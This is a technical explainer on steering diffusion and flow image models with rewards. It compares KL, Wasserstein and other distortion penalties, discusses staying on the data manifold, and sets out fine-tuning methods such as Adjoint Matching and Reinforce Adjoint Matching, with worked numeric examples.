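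The penalty can also be non-quadratic. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* penalizes an ODE control u by ‖u‖^p/p, which makes the size of the best control proportional to the size of the value gradient raised to the power 1/(p − 1). A gradient 1,000 times larger produces a control 1,000 times larger when p = 2 but only 10 times larger when p = 4, so p = 4 spreads the steering more evenly over the sampling run.

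### Dropping a mode and leaving the support

Suppose 10% of the base model's samples belong to a separate mode, and steering removes that mode while keeping the proportions of everything else. The remaining density rises by a factor of 1/0.9, so KL(q‖ρ_1) = log(1/0.9), or about 0.105. Shifting the toy distribution by only 0.46 standard deviations gives the same KL. If the modes are narrow compared with the gap between them, the squared W2 is about 0.1 times the squared gap, or about 10 for a gap of 10.

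KL is asymmetric, and swapping its arguments here gives KL(ρ_1‖q), which is infinite because the base model produces samples that the steered model never does. Nearly all steering methods use KL(q‖ρ_1), which penalizes the loss of a rare mode only slightly. The reward tilt never removes a mode completely, but it can make one extremely rare. If λr is 5 lower for samples in the 10% mode than for the rest, the mode's share falls to 0.07% at a KL of 0.10. In *Flow Density Control*, De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) cite the loss of rare but valuable modes as a reason to consider measures other than KL.

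Now suppose the base distribution lies on a line in the plane, and steering shifts every sample by 0.01 perpendicular to it. The squared W2 is 0.0001 and KL is infinite. If the base distribution has a little thickness, KL is finite but grows without limit as the thickness shrinks. A W2 penalty would therefore discourage the loss of a distant mode but barely penalize this shift, while a KL penalty would do the opposite.

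### Talagrand's inequality

KL does limit W2 when the base distribution is a standard Gaussian. Talagrand's inequality, used earlier for the toy case, holds in any number of dimensions and for every q:

W2²(q, ρ_1) ≤ 2 KL(q‖ρ_1).

Shifting the toy distribution by m gives a squared W2 of m² and a KL of m²/2, so the squared W2 equals its upper bound of twice the KL. Doubling the standard deviation instead gives a squared W2 of 1 and a bound of 1.61. For a base N(0, s²), the bound is 2s² times the KL. Since endpoint KL is at most path KL, limiting the path KL of a model with a Gaussian base also limits how far its outputs can move.

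No inequality holds in the reverse direction, even for a Gaussian. If we round every sample from N(0,1) to the nearest hundredth, the squared W2 is about 0.000008, but KL is infinite.

The inequality becomes much weaker when the base distribution has several modes. Suppose half the mass sits at 0 and half at 10, and steering changes the shares to 51% and 49%. The squared W2 is 1, because 1% of the mass travels 10 units, while twice the KL is only 0.0004. Shifting a small share δ gives a squared W2 of 100δ but a KL of about 2δ², so the ratio of squared W2 to KL grows without limit as δ shrinks. No constant can therefore replace the 2 when there is no probability between the modes. If there is a little, some constant works, but it is very large. For a model that produces distinct kinds of image, a small KL is therefore weak evidence that samples have not moved far.

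### Measures computed from samples

In experiments, researchers usually compare samples after passing them through a feature encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers. The *Fréchet distance* fits a Gaussian to the features of each distribution and computes the squared W2 between the two Gaussians. For a single feature, it is

(difference of means)² + (difference of standard deviations)².

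FID is a Fréchet distance computed on Inception-v3 features, usually between generated images and real photographs. Passaro and colleagues instead compare the fine-tuned model's outputs with the base model's, which separates the effect of fine-tuning from the base model's existing errors. They also compute FID separately for each prompt, because a pooled score can miss a model that repeats a single image for each prompt, since the images still vary between prompts. With only 64 images per prompt, the values are far larger than ordinary FID scores, so they are useful only for comparing models under the same protocol.

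*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares distances between samples, without fitting a Gaussian. For independent samples x and x′ from the steered model, and y and y′ from the base model, one version is

MMD² = E‖x − y‖^b − ½E‖x − x′‖^b − ½E‖y − y′‖^b, with 0 < b < 2.

The distortion measure is zero only when the two distributions are equal. This requires b < 2, because at b = 2 the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means.

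The table below shows these measures computed on the raw numbers, with no encoder and b = 1. Its last column shows the mean squared distance between two independent samples, a simple measure of diversity, before and after the change.

| Change to the base distribution | KL | Squared W2 | Fréchet distance | MMD² | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% at 0 and 10% at 10 → all at 0 | 0.105 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 18 → 0 |
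| N(0,1) on a line in the plane → shifted sideways by 0.01 | infinite | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 2 → 2 |
| N(0,1) → half at −1, half at 1 | infinite | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | 2 → 2 |

The Fréchet distance is zero for the change in the last row because both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1. MMD detects this change, but MMD² has the same value for it as for the dropped mode, even though squared W2 is 25 times larger for the dropped mode. Dropping a share p of the samples raises MMD² in proportion to p² but squared W2 in proportion to p, so MMD is less sensitive to the loss of rare modes.

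Any measure that uses an encoder also depends on which differences the encoder's features capture. Earlier work that Passaro and colleagues cite found that Inception features match human judgments of modern generators poorly, and recommended a newer encoder, DINOv2. Similarly, LPIPS, an older perceptual distance, mainly reflects colour and texture, while DreamSim also captures layout, pose and content.

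Diversity scores usually average such a distance over pairs of images made from the same prompt. They don't compare the images with the base model's, so strange images can raise them as easily as good ones. They also don't count distinct images. If a model produces two images equally often, and the DreamSim distance between them is 1, its average over independent pairs is 0.5. A model with ten equally common images, each 0.3 from the others, scores only 0.27. The *Vendi score* estimates the effective number of distinct samples from the eigenvalues of their similarity matrix. It is 2 for the first model and about 3.2 for the second, which reverses the ranking.

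Precision and recall measure whether steering has added samples unlike the base model's or lost some that the base model produces. Both use a ball around each sample's features, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour from the same model. Precision is the share of steered samples that fall inside some base sample's ball, and recall is the share of base samples that fall inside some steered sample's ball. Coverage is usually defined as the share of base samples whose own ball contains at least one steered sample. Losing a 10% mode lowers recall and coverage by about 10 percentage points. Shrinking a mode from 50% to 5% may barely change them, because they measure whether samples are present, not how many there are. The results also depend on k and the number of samples.

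Real models can have similar pairwise diversity but very different coverage. *Improved techniques* fine-tuned FLUX.2-Klein, an image generator, with several methods, including ReFL, which sends the reward's gradient directly back through a late denoising step. ReFL's outputs had an LPIPS diversity of 0.431, close to the 0.420 of a fourth-power version of the paper's own method, but they covered 5% of the base model's images, while that version's outputs covered 20%. ReFL's images still differed from one another, but few of them resembled the base model's.

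### Turning a penalty into a reward for each sample

KL has the convenience that its optimum is a simple tilt. Passaro and colleagues extend this to other measures of distortion. Let R(q) be a penalty on the whole output distribution, and let γ be its strength. The objective is to maximise

λE_q[r] − KL(q‖ρ_1) − γR(q).

The *first variation* R′(q, x) is the rate at which the penalty rises when q gains a little probability at x, up to a constant that is the same for every x. At the optimum q*, moving a little probability from one sample to another can't change the objective to first order. Hence λr(x) − γR′(q*, x) − log[q*(x)/ρ_1(x)] has the same value for every x, which means that

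q*(x) is proportional to ρ_1(x) exp(λr(x) − γR′(q*, x)).

This is a reward tilt that adds −γR′(q*, x) to the reward of each sample x. The solution is unique if R is convex, meaning that the penalty of a mixture of two distributions is at most the average of their penalties.

The squared W2 is also convex in this sense. The first variation of ½W2² has gradient y − S(y), where S is the optimal map from the steered distribution back to the base. Without the KL term, setting the gradient of the total reward to zero gives λ∇r(y) = y − S(y), the same condition given earlier for the proximal map.

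The extra reward depends on the unknown q*, so the formula does not give the answer directly. In the toy case, suppose r(x) = x and the penalty is half the squared mean, R(q) = ½m². Its first variation is mx, so the total reward is (λ − γm)x and the tilt has mean λ − γm. This must equal m, so m = λ/(1 + γ). With λ = 2 and γ = 1, the mean is 1. But if we start from the base and repeatedly tilt the base using the latest mean, the mean alternates between 2 and 0 and never reaches 1.

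Passaro and colleagues avoid such jumps with small gradient steps, and recompute the extra reward from the current model's samples as training proceeds. For each prompt they generate 24 images, compute each image's extra reward and add it to its ordinary reward after normalisation. No gradient passes through the penalty or the encoder, so the method also works when the reward is not differentiable. They keep a velocity penalty in place of the KL term. The paper tries three distribution penalties:

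- The MMD reward is the sample's average distance to the steered model's other samples minus its average distance to the base model's samples, with both distances raised to the power b. It pushes samples apart and pulls them toward the base distribution.
- The DreamSim reward is higher when an image is less similar, on average, to the other images from the same prompt. It contains no pull toward the base distribution.
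- The Fréchet reward corrects the mean and covariance of the features. With a single feature whose mean is already right, it is −(1 − s_base/s_steered) times the squared distance from the mean, where s denotes a standard deviation. Unusual samples therefore earn a bonus when the steered model has become too narrow and a penalty when it has become too wide.

The authors compute the MMD version without an encoder, using the image model's own compressed representation and eight base samples per prompt. For the Fréchet version, 24 images are too few to estimate a covariance matrix, so they average within-prompt covariances over many prompts and training steps. They acknowledge that this makes the penalty non-convex, so its optimum may not be unique.

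The MMD reward can restore lost variety only while the model still produces some of it. In the dropped-mode example with b = 1, the MMD reward is 2 higher for a sample at 10 than for a sample at 0, but this difference has no effect if the model never outputs 10. If the mode still has a 1% share, about 21% of groups of 24 contain at least one sample from it. This is a reason to apply the penalty from the start of training instead of trying to repair a collapsed model.

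### Flow Density Control

*Flow Density Control* starts from the same first variation but replaces the average reward with more general goals. A developer who cares about the worst outputs might maximise the average reward of the lowest-scoring 10% of samples, while a chemist searching for one exceptional molecule might maximise the average of the top 10%. Which samples count depends on the whole distribution, so neither goal is an average of a fixed reward. De Santi and colleagues also allow distortion to be measured with Wasserstein distances, MMD or Rényi divergences (a family that includes KL as a limit).

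Their algorithm turns the problem into a sequence of ordinary KL-regularised fine-tuning runs. Let G(q) be the complete objective, including the penalty for leaving the base model. Each round has two steps:

1. Estimate the gradient of G's first variation at the current model.
2. Fine-tune with that first variation as the reward, using a KL penalty of strength η toward the previous round's model.

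The KL penalty in step 2 limits the size of each update, while the penalty inside G keeps the final model close to the base. In the toy example with λ = 2 and γ = 1, each round changes the mean from m to m + (2 − 2m)/η. With η = 4, the mean moves through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 toward 1, whereas the direct iteration jumped back and forth.

Most of the gradients are practical to estimate. For the worst 10% of samples, the gradient is that of the ordinary reward on samples below the 10% quantile and zero on the rest, up to a constant factor. For the Wasserstein-1 distance, which averages the displacement without squaring it, one trains a second network, with slope at most 1, to give steered samples higher values than base samples. The gradient of this network shows how to reduce the distance. Of the measures the paper lists, only the Rényi divergences require an estimate of the density.

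De Santi and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges, both in an idealised version and under more realistic assumptions about errors in each round. The wider choice of objectives requires more computation, since every round is a separate fine-tuning run. The method also needs the gradient of the reward, whereas Passaro and colleagues' method needs only its value.

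## Do steered samples stay on the data manifold?

A KL penalty keeps steered samples near the data manifold if the base model's samples lie near it and the reward isn't badly wrong away from it. A W2 penalty can let them leave it entirely. The drift-relative transport cost falls in between, letting samples move off the manifold by a few times its thickness. Whether that counts as leaving depends on the definition.

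### What "on the manifold" can mean

Under the strictest definition, a sample is on the data manifold if it lies in the *support* of the base distribution, the smallest closed set that contains all of its probability. Steered samples stay in the support if the steered distribution has finite KL divergence from the base. A squared W2 penalty lets them leave it, because moving a sample a distance ε in any direction adds only about ε² to the penalty.

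A looser definition asks only that samples stay within a thin neighbourhood of the manifold. The natural unit is the manifold's thickness, meaning the typical distance of base samples from its centre. KL limits departures here too, but less than one might expect. If a region has probability p under the base model and p′ after steering, then

KL(q‖ρ_1) ≥ p′ log(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)].

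Suppose the distance from the centre is Gaussian. The region more than five thicknesses away then has a base probability of about 6 in 10 million. A KL of 2, enough to shift the toy distribution by two standard deviations, still allows 17% of steered samples to fall there. The reward tilt puts that many there if λr is 12.8 higher in that region than elsewhere, so a large enough error in the reward can overcome a KL penalty.

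By the third definition, which is perceptual, samples are on the manifold if they look real. This is what users care about, but distance doesn't determine it. Faint grain over a whole picture and a sixth finger on one hand can change the pixels by the same total amount, even though the finger makes the picture look less real.

Pandey, Sofian and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Control for Guidance in Diffusion Models*, move between these definitions. They penalise path KL and state, without proof, that this keeps the final image near the image manifold. Their evidence is perceptual. When restoring ImageNet photographs from a complicated blur, their method reached an FID of 34.31 (lower is better), against 78.07 for the best earlier method that used a pretrained model. But the task was to recover particular photographs, so a more accurate reconstruction would also lower FID, even if both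 methods' outputs were equally close to the manifold.

### What a trained model does to the KL guarantee

For a trained model, the strict guarantee rules out almost nothing, because the model's support is the entire space. If the network's velocity has a finite Lipschitz constant, the ODE maps noise space one-to-one onto all of image space. A stochastic sampler that adds Gaussian noise in its last step can also reach every point.

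KL also measures distance from the base model's outputs, including the defective ones. Suppose 2% of a base model's images contain malformed hands, and a faulty reward gives those images a λr that is 3 higher than the rest. The tilt raises their share to 29%, at a KL of only 0.55. KL adds no extra penalty for the malformed hands because the base model already produces such images.

Errors in the learned score probably matter more with steering. The control moves partially denoised samples into regions that were rare in training, where the network had few examples to learn how to move them back toward the data. A penalty on the control limits how often this happens, but it doesn't correct the network's errors in those regions.

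### A calculation with a thin Gaussian

A simple model of a manifold with thickness is a Gaussian in the plane with standard deviation 1 along one axis and a small standard deviation s across it. We take the reward to be the sum of the two coordinates, so it increases at the same rate along both axes. The numbers below are calculated from the Gaussian formulas in the earlier sections, not taken from a paper.

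| Penalty | Shift along | Shift across | Thicknesses across, for s = 0.01 and λ = 2 | Thicknesses across, with λ set for a shift of 2 along |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (reward tilt) | λ | λs² | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Drift-relative cost | πλ/2 | πλs/2 | 3.1 | 2 |
| ½W2² | λ | λ | 200 | 200 |

The last column removes the advantage that the drift-relative cost gets from pushing harder at the same λ. The ranking doesn't change.

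As a multiple of the manifold's thickness s, the shift off the manifold is λs under KL, which goes to zero as the manifold gets thinner, and λ/s under W2, which grows without limit. Under the drift-relative cost it is πλ/2 for every s. At λ = 2, the centre of the steered distribution therefore lies further from the manifold than 99.8% of base samples do, however thin the manifold is. Almost all steered samples are unusual by the base model's own spread, even though the centre is only 0.031 from the manifold in absolute distance, compared with a shift of 3.1 along it.

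A linear reward has no peak, which exaggerates the W2 result. In *How to Guide Your Flow*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive formulas for a Gaussian base and a reward equal to minus the squared distance from a target point. Suppose the target lies one unit off the manifold, with s and λ as before. In the thin direction, their formulas give a shift of 0.04 thicknesses for the tilt and 5.9 for the drift-relative optimum. The W2 solution moves 80 thicknesses, or 80% of the way to the target.

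### How the base flow protects the manifold

To turn noise of standard deviation 1 into the thin Gaussian, the base flow squeezes points together across the manifold by a factor of 100, along with whatever a control has added. A displacement made at time t, when the width is σ_t = √((1 − t)² + s²t²), reaches the end multiplied by

J_t = s/σ_t.

J_t is the derivative of the *flow map*, the function that takes a point at time t to its endpoint under the base ODE. In general, this derivative is a Jacobian matrix.

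Huang and colleagues show that the same Jacobian appears in the optimal control for the drift-relative problem, which equals λ times the transposed Jacobian times the reward gradient at the endpoint. Strictly, the Jacobian and the endpoint belong to the controlled flow, but they prove that the base flow gives nearly the same control when λ is small. In the thin Gaussian with a linear reward, the two flows give exactly the same control.

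The push across the manifold is therefore λJ_t, and the flow then shrinks its effect by another factor of J_t. Adding up over time gives

λ∫₀¹ J_t² dt = πλs/2.

A pull of strength 1 across the manifold produces a push of 0.01λ at the start of the run, 0.02λ halfway through and 0.1λ at t = 0.9. The push exceeds half strength only in the last 2% of the run. Neither factor applies to the W2 solution, because it moves finished samples, after the flow has stopped squeezing.

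The tilt damps the pull even more because its control depends on the derivative of the *denoiser*, the average finished sample E[X_1 | X_t = x], instead of the derivative of the flow map. In the thin direction, the denoiser's derivative is ts²/σ_t², which is 0.0002 at t = 1/2.

Huang and colleagues prove a version of this damping for a base distribution that lies exactly on a smooth manifold, which may be curved. Any nudge to a point at time t leaves its endpoint on the manifold, so the endpoint can only move in a tangent direction. If J is the Jacobian and w the nudge, then Jw is tangent, and its inner product with any vector v perpendicular to the manifold is zero. This holds for every w, so Jᵀv = 0, which means the transposed Jacobian removes the entire perpendicular part of the reward gradient.

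They conclude that the controlled path stays on the manifold by construction. However, when the manifold has some thickness, as in the thin Gaussian example, the Jacobian has a small but non-zero singular value in the direction across the manifold, and this value rises to 1 as t approaches 1. Some off-manifold push therefore remains, nearly all of it near t = 1.

### Gradients that break the structure, and a repair

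Adding the reward gradient at the noisy sample to the drift, the shortcut that Uehara and colleagues warn against, can also push samples off the manifold. Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, analyse this shortcut for data in a flat subspace, X = AU, where A has orthonormal columns and U has far fewer coordinates than X. They take a linear reward g·x whose gradient g is perpendicular to the subspace, so all points in the subspace have the same reward. If the guidance strength stays above b_0 over the relevant times, the average steered sample has an off-subspace component of more than exp(−5/2)b_0 (about 0.08b_0) times g.

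That bound assumes a particular noise schedule. In the thin Gaussian, with an exact ODE and the linear interpolant, the same shortcut moves samples by roughly λs·log(2/s) across the manifold. As s shrinks, this distance goes to zero, but its ratio to the manifold's thickness keeps growing. How severe the failure is therefore depends on the sampler and on the unit of distance.

Guo and colleagues repair the shortcut by taking the gradient through the denoiser. With a target reward y and a strength β_t, their guidance is

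−β_t ∇_x (y − g·E[X_1 | X_t = x])².

They prove that this vector always lies in the subspace, for any g and any data distribution on the subspace. The denoiser's output is an average of points in the subspace, so it lies there too, and it depends only on the part of x in the subspace. Its derivative therefore has no perpendicular component. In their simulations, the direct gradient led to much larger off-subspace errors than the repaired one. This test requires knowing the subspace, which isn't known for photographs.

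The proof relies on the manifold being flat. On a curved manifold, an average of several possible samples can lie far from all of them, so at high noise the gradient through the denoiser may not follow the curve. A flow map avoids this problem because its endpoint is one of the base model's samples. Its advantage over the denoiser is therefore greatest early in the run, when many images are still possible.

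Earlier work tried to keep samples on the manifold with less compute than differentiating through the network requires. According to the comparison by Huang and colleagues, *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion* (Yutong He, Naoki Murata and colleagues, 2023) projects a one-step estimate of the finished image, takes the reward gradient there without the network's Jacobian, and then adds noise to return to time t. Huang and colleagues show that returning by renoising amounts to changing the guidance strength over time. That change multiplies the whole gradient by one number, so only the projection could remove the perpendicular part while keeping the tangent part.

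### What is lost when the Jacobian is dropped

Large-scale methods often use the reward gradient at the endpoint without multiplying it by the transposed Jacobian. Huang and colleagues call this the Euclidean gradient. Skipping the multiplication saves memory, since differentiating through their flow map takes about 48 GB at 512 by 512 pixels.

In the thin Gaussian, dropping the Jacobian removes one of the two factors of J_t. The flow still shrinks the effect of each push, but the push is no longer damped. With s = 0.01 and λ = 2, samples shift by 2.5 along the manifold and by 10.6 thicknesses across it. With λ set to give a shift of 2 along the manifold, the Euclidean gradient moves samples 8.5 thicknesses off it, compared with 2 for the exact control.

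Large time steps make this worse because the flow can't shrink a push added in the last step. With four equal Euler steps, the last Euclidean push alone moves the sample by λ/4, which is 50 thicknesses at λ = 2. With fifty steps, it moves the sample by 4 thicknesses. Using the Jacobian at the start of the last step would reduce the movement with four steps from 50 thicknesses to 2.

Stopping the guidance early avoids most of the damage. If the Euclidean push acts only until t = ¼ and the base flow then runs alone, a shift of 2 along the manifold comes with a shift of only about 2 thicknesses across it, as with the exact control. That shift requires λ ≈ 7.1 because the push acts for only a quarter of the run. Huang and colleagues stopped at the same point when guiding an image generator with human-preference rewards. Stopping there improved prompt accuracy at every computing budget they tried,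 while guiding to the end produced visible artifacts.

They also compared the two gradients on images, using a flow map distilled from the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev and a mixture of learned rewards. GenEval, a benchmark that uses object detectors to check the objects in an image and their number, colour and position, gave these accuracies at 100 network evaluations per image:

| Sampling method | GenEval accuracy |
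|---|---|
| Flow map without guidance (8 evaluations) | 0.668 |
| Euclidean gradient | 0.766 |
| Gradient with the Jacobian | 0.800 |

In the paper's example images, the Euclidean gradient reached a higher reward but produced artifacts, which fits the theory. GenEval is useful because its detectors are separate from the rewards. It doesn't measure realism, though, so an image with the right number of dogs can pass and still look wrong.

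The advantage disappeared when the best possible output was a real photograph. Huang and colleagues restored dog and face photographs from low-resolution, motion-blurred or partly masked versions, rewarding agreement with the damaged image. The Jacobian version recovered pixel values more accurately in all six combinations of subject and damage, but the Euclidean version had the lower FID in five. They attribute this to the reward already pointing toward the manifold, which leaves little perpendicular gradient to remove.

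Mammadov and colleagues found the opposite when they fine-tuned a text-to-image flow map with each gradient. They used HPSv2 as the reward and compared the models after 800 training steps.

| Reward gradient | HPSv2 | PickScore | ImageReward | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the Jacobian | 0.377 | 22.59 | 1.34 | 0.163 |
| Euclidean | 0.395 | 22.83 | 1.40 | 0.195 |

The Euclidean gradient scored best on every metric, and it also led on HPSv2 and diversity in a comparison over three random seeds. Mammadov and colleagues used it for all their main image experiments. But none of these metrics measures distance from the manifold, and both HPSv2 and a diversity score can easily miss artifacts.

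In the thin Gaussian example, dropping the Jacobian at a fixed λ multiplies the shift off the manifold by 3.4 and reduces the shift along it by about a fifth. If the reward pulls mainly off the manifold, this would explain why the Euclidean gradient achieves a higher reward. Errors in the network's Jacobian, or faster training with larger gradients, could also explain it. Having people check samples from the two models for artifacts at equal reward would help separate these explanations.

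Dropping the Jacobian also means that the Euclidean update is generally not the gradient of the value function, so the proof that training ends at the optimal control for the transport problem no longer applies. The model may still be good, but its closeness to the base model has to be measured experimentally.

Guidance can miss distant modes even when it keeps the Jacobian. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) compares flow-map guidance with a method that evaluates the reward at a single random finished sample. For a quadratic reward, both use a transposed Jacobian to pull a single endpoint toward the target, so they miss the long-range attraction toward distant modes that the exact reward tilt provides. A guided sample can therefore stay on the manifold but be stuck in the wrong part of it.

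### When steering should leave the training region

A chemist may want a molecule unlike any in the training data, so keeping samples close to that data can be counterproductive. Besides steering toward a few exceptional designs, De Santi and colleagues consider "manifold exploration", which they define as maximising the *entropy* of the output distribution, −E_q[log q(x)]. Entropy is larger when samples are more spread out.

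Maximising entropy alone would spread samples over the whole space. If the objective is instead entropy minus α times KL(q‖ρ_1), with α > 0, the optimal density is proportional to ρ_1 raised to the power α/(1 + α). For α = 1, it is proportional to the square root of the base density. If the base has two modes, each with uniform density over a region of the same size, a mode with 10% of the samples rises to 25%. In the thin Gaussian, both standard deviations grow by 41%, so the spread across the manifold grows by the same factor as the spread along it.

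This kind of exploration finds rare samples inside the base model's support. Reaching designs outside the support requires a penalty that stays finite there, such as a transport cost. But a short move can turn a stable molecule into an impossible one, and the base model provides no evidence about validity outside its support. That evidence has to come from the reward, a physical simulation or a laboratory test.

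When researchers know the geometry of the space, it can help them choose the penalty. De Santi and colleagues give the example of protein docking, the prediction of how molecules fit together, where the geometry is known but KL can't account for it. A transport distance can measure movement within that geometry, so moving between physically similar arrangements adds little to the penalty, even if the base model rarely produces those arrangements.

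## How is the control learned by fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning starts from a copy of the base network and trains it until its velocity equals the base velocity plus the optimal control. The optimal control is a multiple of the value gradient ∇V_t, so nearly every method amounts to estimating that gradient from generated samples and their rewards. Some methods aim for the reward tilt or another path-KL optimum, and others aim for the drift-relative transport optimum.

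### A common regression

Lee and colleagues show that a long list of methods minimise the same kind of loss, averaged over times and noisy samples:

C_t ‖s_θ − (s_base + γ_t ĝ_t)‖²

Here s_θ is the score of the network in training, s_base is the base score, and ĝ_t is the method's estimate of ∇V_t. The factors C_t and γ_t set the weight of each time t. Some methods add a second term that keeps s_θ close to its previous version, which limits the size of each update.

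Lee and colleagues divide the estimates into first-order ones, which use the gradient of the reward, and zeroth-order ones, which use only its value. First-order estimates have little random error, but those that take little compute evaluate the reward on the denoiser's prediction of the finished image. Early in the run, that prediction is a blurred average of many possible images, and the reward gradient at this average can differ greatly from the gradients at the images themselves. Zeroth-order estimates avoid this bias by scoring finished samples, but they become noisy late in the run, when each step adds so little randomness that its effect on the reward is hard to detect.

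Running the sampler to the end before taking a reward gradient removes the blur but takes more computation. DRaFT-K (2023) does this only for the last K steps and applies no guidance before them.

Losses of the same form can have different solutions. Training converges when the network matches the estimates made from its own samples, so a biased estimate leads to a different output distribution.

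### Adjoint Matching

The most direct method simulates the steered process, computes the reward minus the control cost, and differentiates this through every sampling step with respect to the network's parameters. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out that this requires either storing the whole simulation in memory or solving a second equation backwards in time. Training can also be unstable because the problem is highly non-convex. Earlier regression methods were more stable in principle, but they had to weight each path to imitate samples from the optimal process. The variance of these weights grows exponentially with the dimension, which makes the methods impractical for images.

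Adjoint Matching is a regression without such weights. For one path of the current steered process, let S_t be the final reward minus the remaining control cost:

S_t = λr(X_1) − ½∫_t^1 ‖u_s(X_s)‖² ds.

The *adjoint* z_t is the gradient of S_t with respect to X_t, keeping the sampler's later random draws fixed. At the end of the path it is z_1 = λ∇r(X_1), and going backwards in time it follows

−dz_t/dt = (∇a_t)ᵀz_t + (∇u_t)ᵀ(σ_tz_t − u_t),

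where a_t is the base drift, and ∇a_t and ∇u_t are Jacobians. Averaged over all paths through a point x, z_t is the gradient of the value that the current control achieves from there. The optimal control is the only one that equals σ_t times this average everywhere, so the network can regress u_t on σ_tz_t, generate new paths and repeat. This basic version gives the same weight updates as differentiating the simulation, so it gains nothing by itself.

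The improvement comes from dropping the second term. At the optimum, u_t(x) equals the average of σ_tz_t over the paths through x, so σ_tz_t − u_t averages to zero. Multiplying by (∇u_t)ᵀ doesn't change this, because that matrix is the same for every path through x. The term therefore adds noise and computation but no information, and without it the equation becomes the *lean adjoint*:

−dz_t/dt = (∇a_t)ᵀz_t, with z_1 = λ∇r(X_1).

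The formula V_t(x) = log E[exp(λr(X_1)) | X_t = x] leads to the same result. Its gradient is an average of Jᵀλ∇r(X_1) over base paths, weighted by exp(λr(X_1)), where J is the derivative of the base process's endpoint with respect to x. Jᵀλ∇r(X_1) is the lean adjoint, and the weights turn base paths into optimally steered paths. The value gradient is therefore the average of the lean adjoint over optimally steered paths.

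The lean adjoint equals the gradient of the objective only at the optimum. When training begins, the paths come from the base model, and the lean adjoint averages to the gradient of λE[r(X_1) | X_t = x], the plain average reward scaled by λ. The exponential weighting enters only as the network's samples shift toward high reward. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the optimal control is the only critical point of the expected loss, so training can't converge to any other control if the network is flexible enough.

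With the linear interpolant and the memoryless schedule, the base drift is 2v_base(x, t) − x/t. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. Draw noise X_0 and simulate the current model v_θ in steps of length h: X_{t+h} = X_t + h[2v_θ(X_t, t) − X_t/t] + σ_t√h ε, with fresh Gaussian noise ε at each step.
2. Compute the reward gradient at the finished sample and set z_1 = λ∇r(X_1).
3. Go back along the stored path using the base network: z_{t−h} = z_t + h[2∇v_base(X_t, t) − I/t]ᵀz_t.
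4. Treating the path and the adjoint as constants, update the weights to reduce the sum over t of ‖(2/σ_t)(v_θ − v_base) − σ_tz_t‖².

At t = 0 the term x/t is infinite, so an implementation has to start slightly later or modify the schedule there. The loss is smallest when v_θ equals v_base plus (1 − t)/t times the average of z_t, which is the velocity of the steered ODE derived earlier. Step 3 differentiates the base network but not the network in training, which saves computation.

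In the toy case, with base N(0,1) and r(x) = x, the lean adjoint is λt/[(1 − t)² + t²] on every path, so a single path gives the exact control. For images, the lean adjoint varies from path to path, and the regression has to average out the differences.

### Policy gradients

Adjoint Matching needs the gradient of the reward, but some rewards have no useful gradient. Examples include GenEval's object checks and an edit distance that measures whether an image spells a requested word correctly.

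Policy-gradient methods need only the reward's value, not its gradient. They treat each sampling step as a random action and make the actions that preceded high rewards more likely. If a step of length δ adds noise σ_t√δ ε, where ε is standard Gaussian, then the average of r(X_1)ε, divided by σ_t√δ, approximates the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the position after the step. These methods require a stochastic sampler because the steps of an ODE sampler are deterministic. DDPO and DPOK (both 2023) applied policy gradients to diffusion models, and Flow-GRPO (2025) extended them to flow models by replacing the ODE with an SDE.

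The estimate is noisy. In the toy case with 20 steps and σ_t = 1, the average of r(X_1)ε near the end of the run is about 0.22, but individual samples have a standard deviation of about 1. Estimating the average to within 10% therefore takes about 2,000 samples.

These methods solve different problems depending on the penalty they add to the reward. The original DDPO maximises the reward alone. DPOK and Flow-GRPO also penalise the KL divergence between the steered and base distributions of each step. These terms add up to the path KL, so both methods address the stochastic control problem discussed earlier, including its initial-value bias. A memoryless schedule would remove the bias, but according to Bergmeister and colleagues, methods in this family tune their noise schedules empirically.

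Many of these methods also clip updates that would change the probability of a step too much. Clipping compares the model with the recent version that generated the samples, not with the base model, so it makes each update safer but doesn't limit the total drift over thousands of updates. Without a KL term, the distance from the base model depends mainly on when the developer stops training.

### Reward values in a pretraining-style loss

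Reinforce Adjoint Matching (RAM), by Bergmeister and colleagues, also needs only reward values, but it uses them in a regression much like the one that trained the base model.

The value gradient has two parts, the gradient of the expected final reward and the gradient of the remaining control cost. For the first, the REINFORCE identity moves the derivative from the reward to a probability density:

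∇_xE[r(X_1) | X_t = x] = E[r(X_1)∇_x log p(X_1 | x) | X_t = x].

Here p(X_1 | x) is the density of finishing at X_1 from x. Nobody can compute it for an image model, but its gradient follows from Bayes' rule. It is the gradient of the log-density of noising X_1 into x, which is a known Gaussian, minus the score at x. For the linear interpolant, this gives

∇_x log p(X_1 | x) = [t/(1 − t)] [(X_1 − X_0) − v_t(x)],

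where X_0 is the noise that turns X_1 into x at time t. Converting the value gradient to a velocity multiplies it by (1 − t)/t, which cancels the first factor. The regression target for v_θ is therefore

v_base(X_t) + λr(X_1)[(X_1 − X_0) − v_θ(X_t)].

In pretraining, the target for the velocity is X_1 − X_0. In fine-tuning, a positive reward for an image pulls the velocity toward the line leading to that image, a negative reward pushes it away, and a zero reward pulls it back to the base velocity.

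RAM also avoids simulating the SDE. Because the optimal control leaves the distribution of each image's noised versions unchanged, RAM can generate an image with an ordinary ODE sampler, score it once, and mix it with fresh noise. Bergmeister and colleagues make eight such mixtures from each image. This method is exact for the base model and at the optimum, but not for the models in between during training.

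RAM's larger approximation is dropping the gradient of the control cost. Bergmeister and colleagues tested several ways of keeping it. Estimating the cost at one random intermediate time gave a very noisy target, and the less noisy alternative needed a stored stochastic path and a backward sweep, much like Adjoint Matching. In a two-dimensional test, RAM was the least noisy estimator.

RAM's target distribution differs somewhat from the exact one because RAM approximates the velocity correction. As the reward scale increases from 0 to λ, the velocity changes at a rate equal to the covariance, at that scale, between the reward and X_1 − X_0, given X_t. The exact correction integrates this rate from 0 to λ, while RAM multiplies the rate at λ by λ. The two corrections agree for a Gaussian base with a linear reward, and approximately for any model when λ is small.

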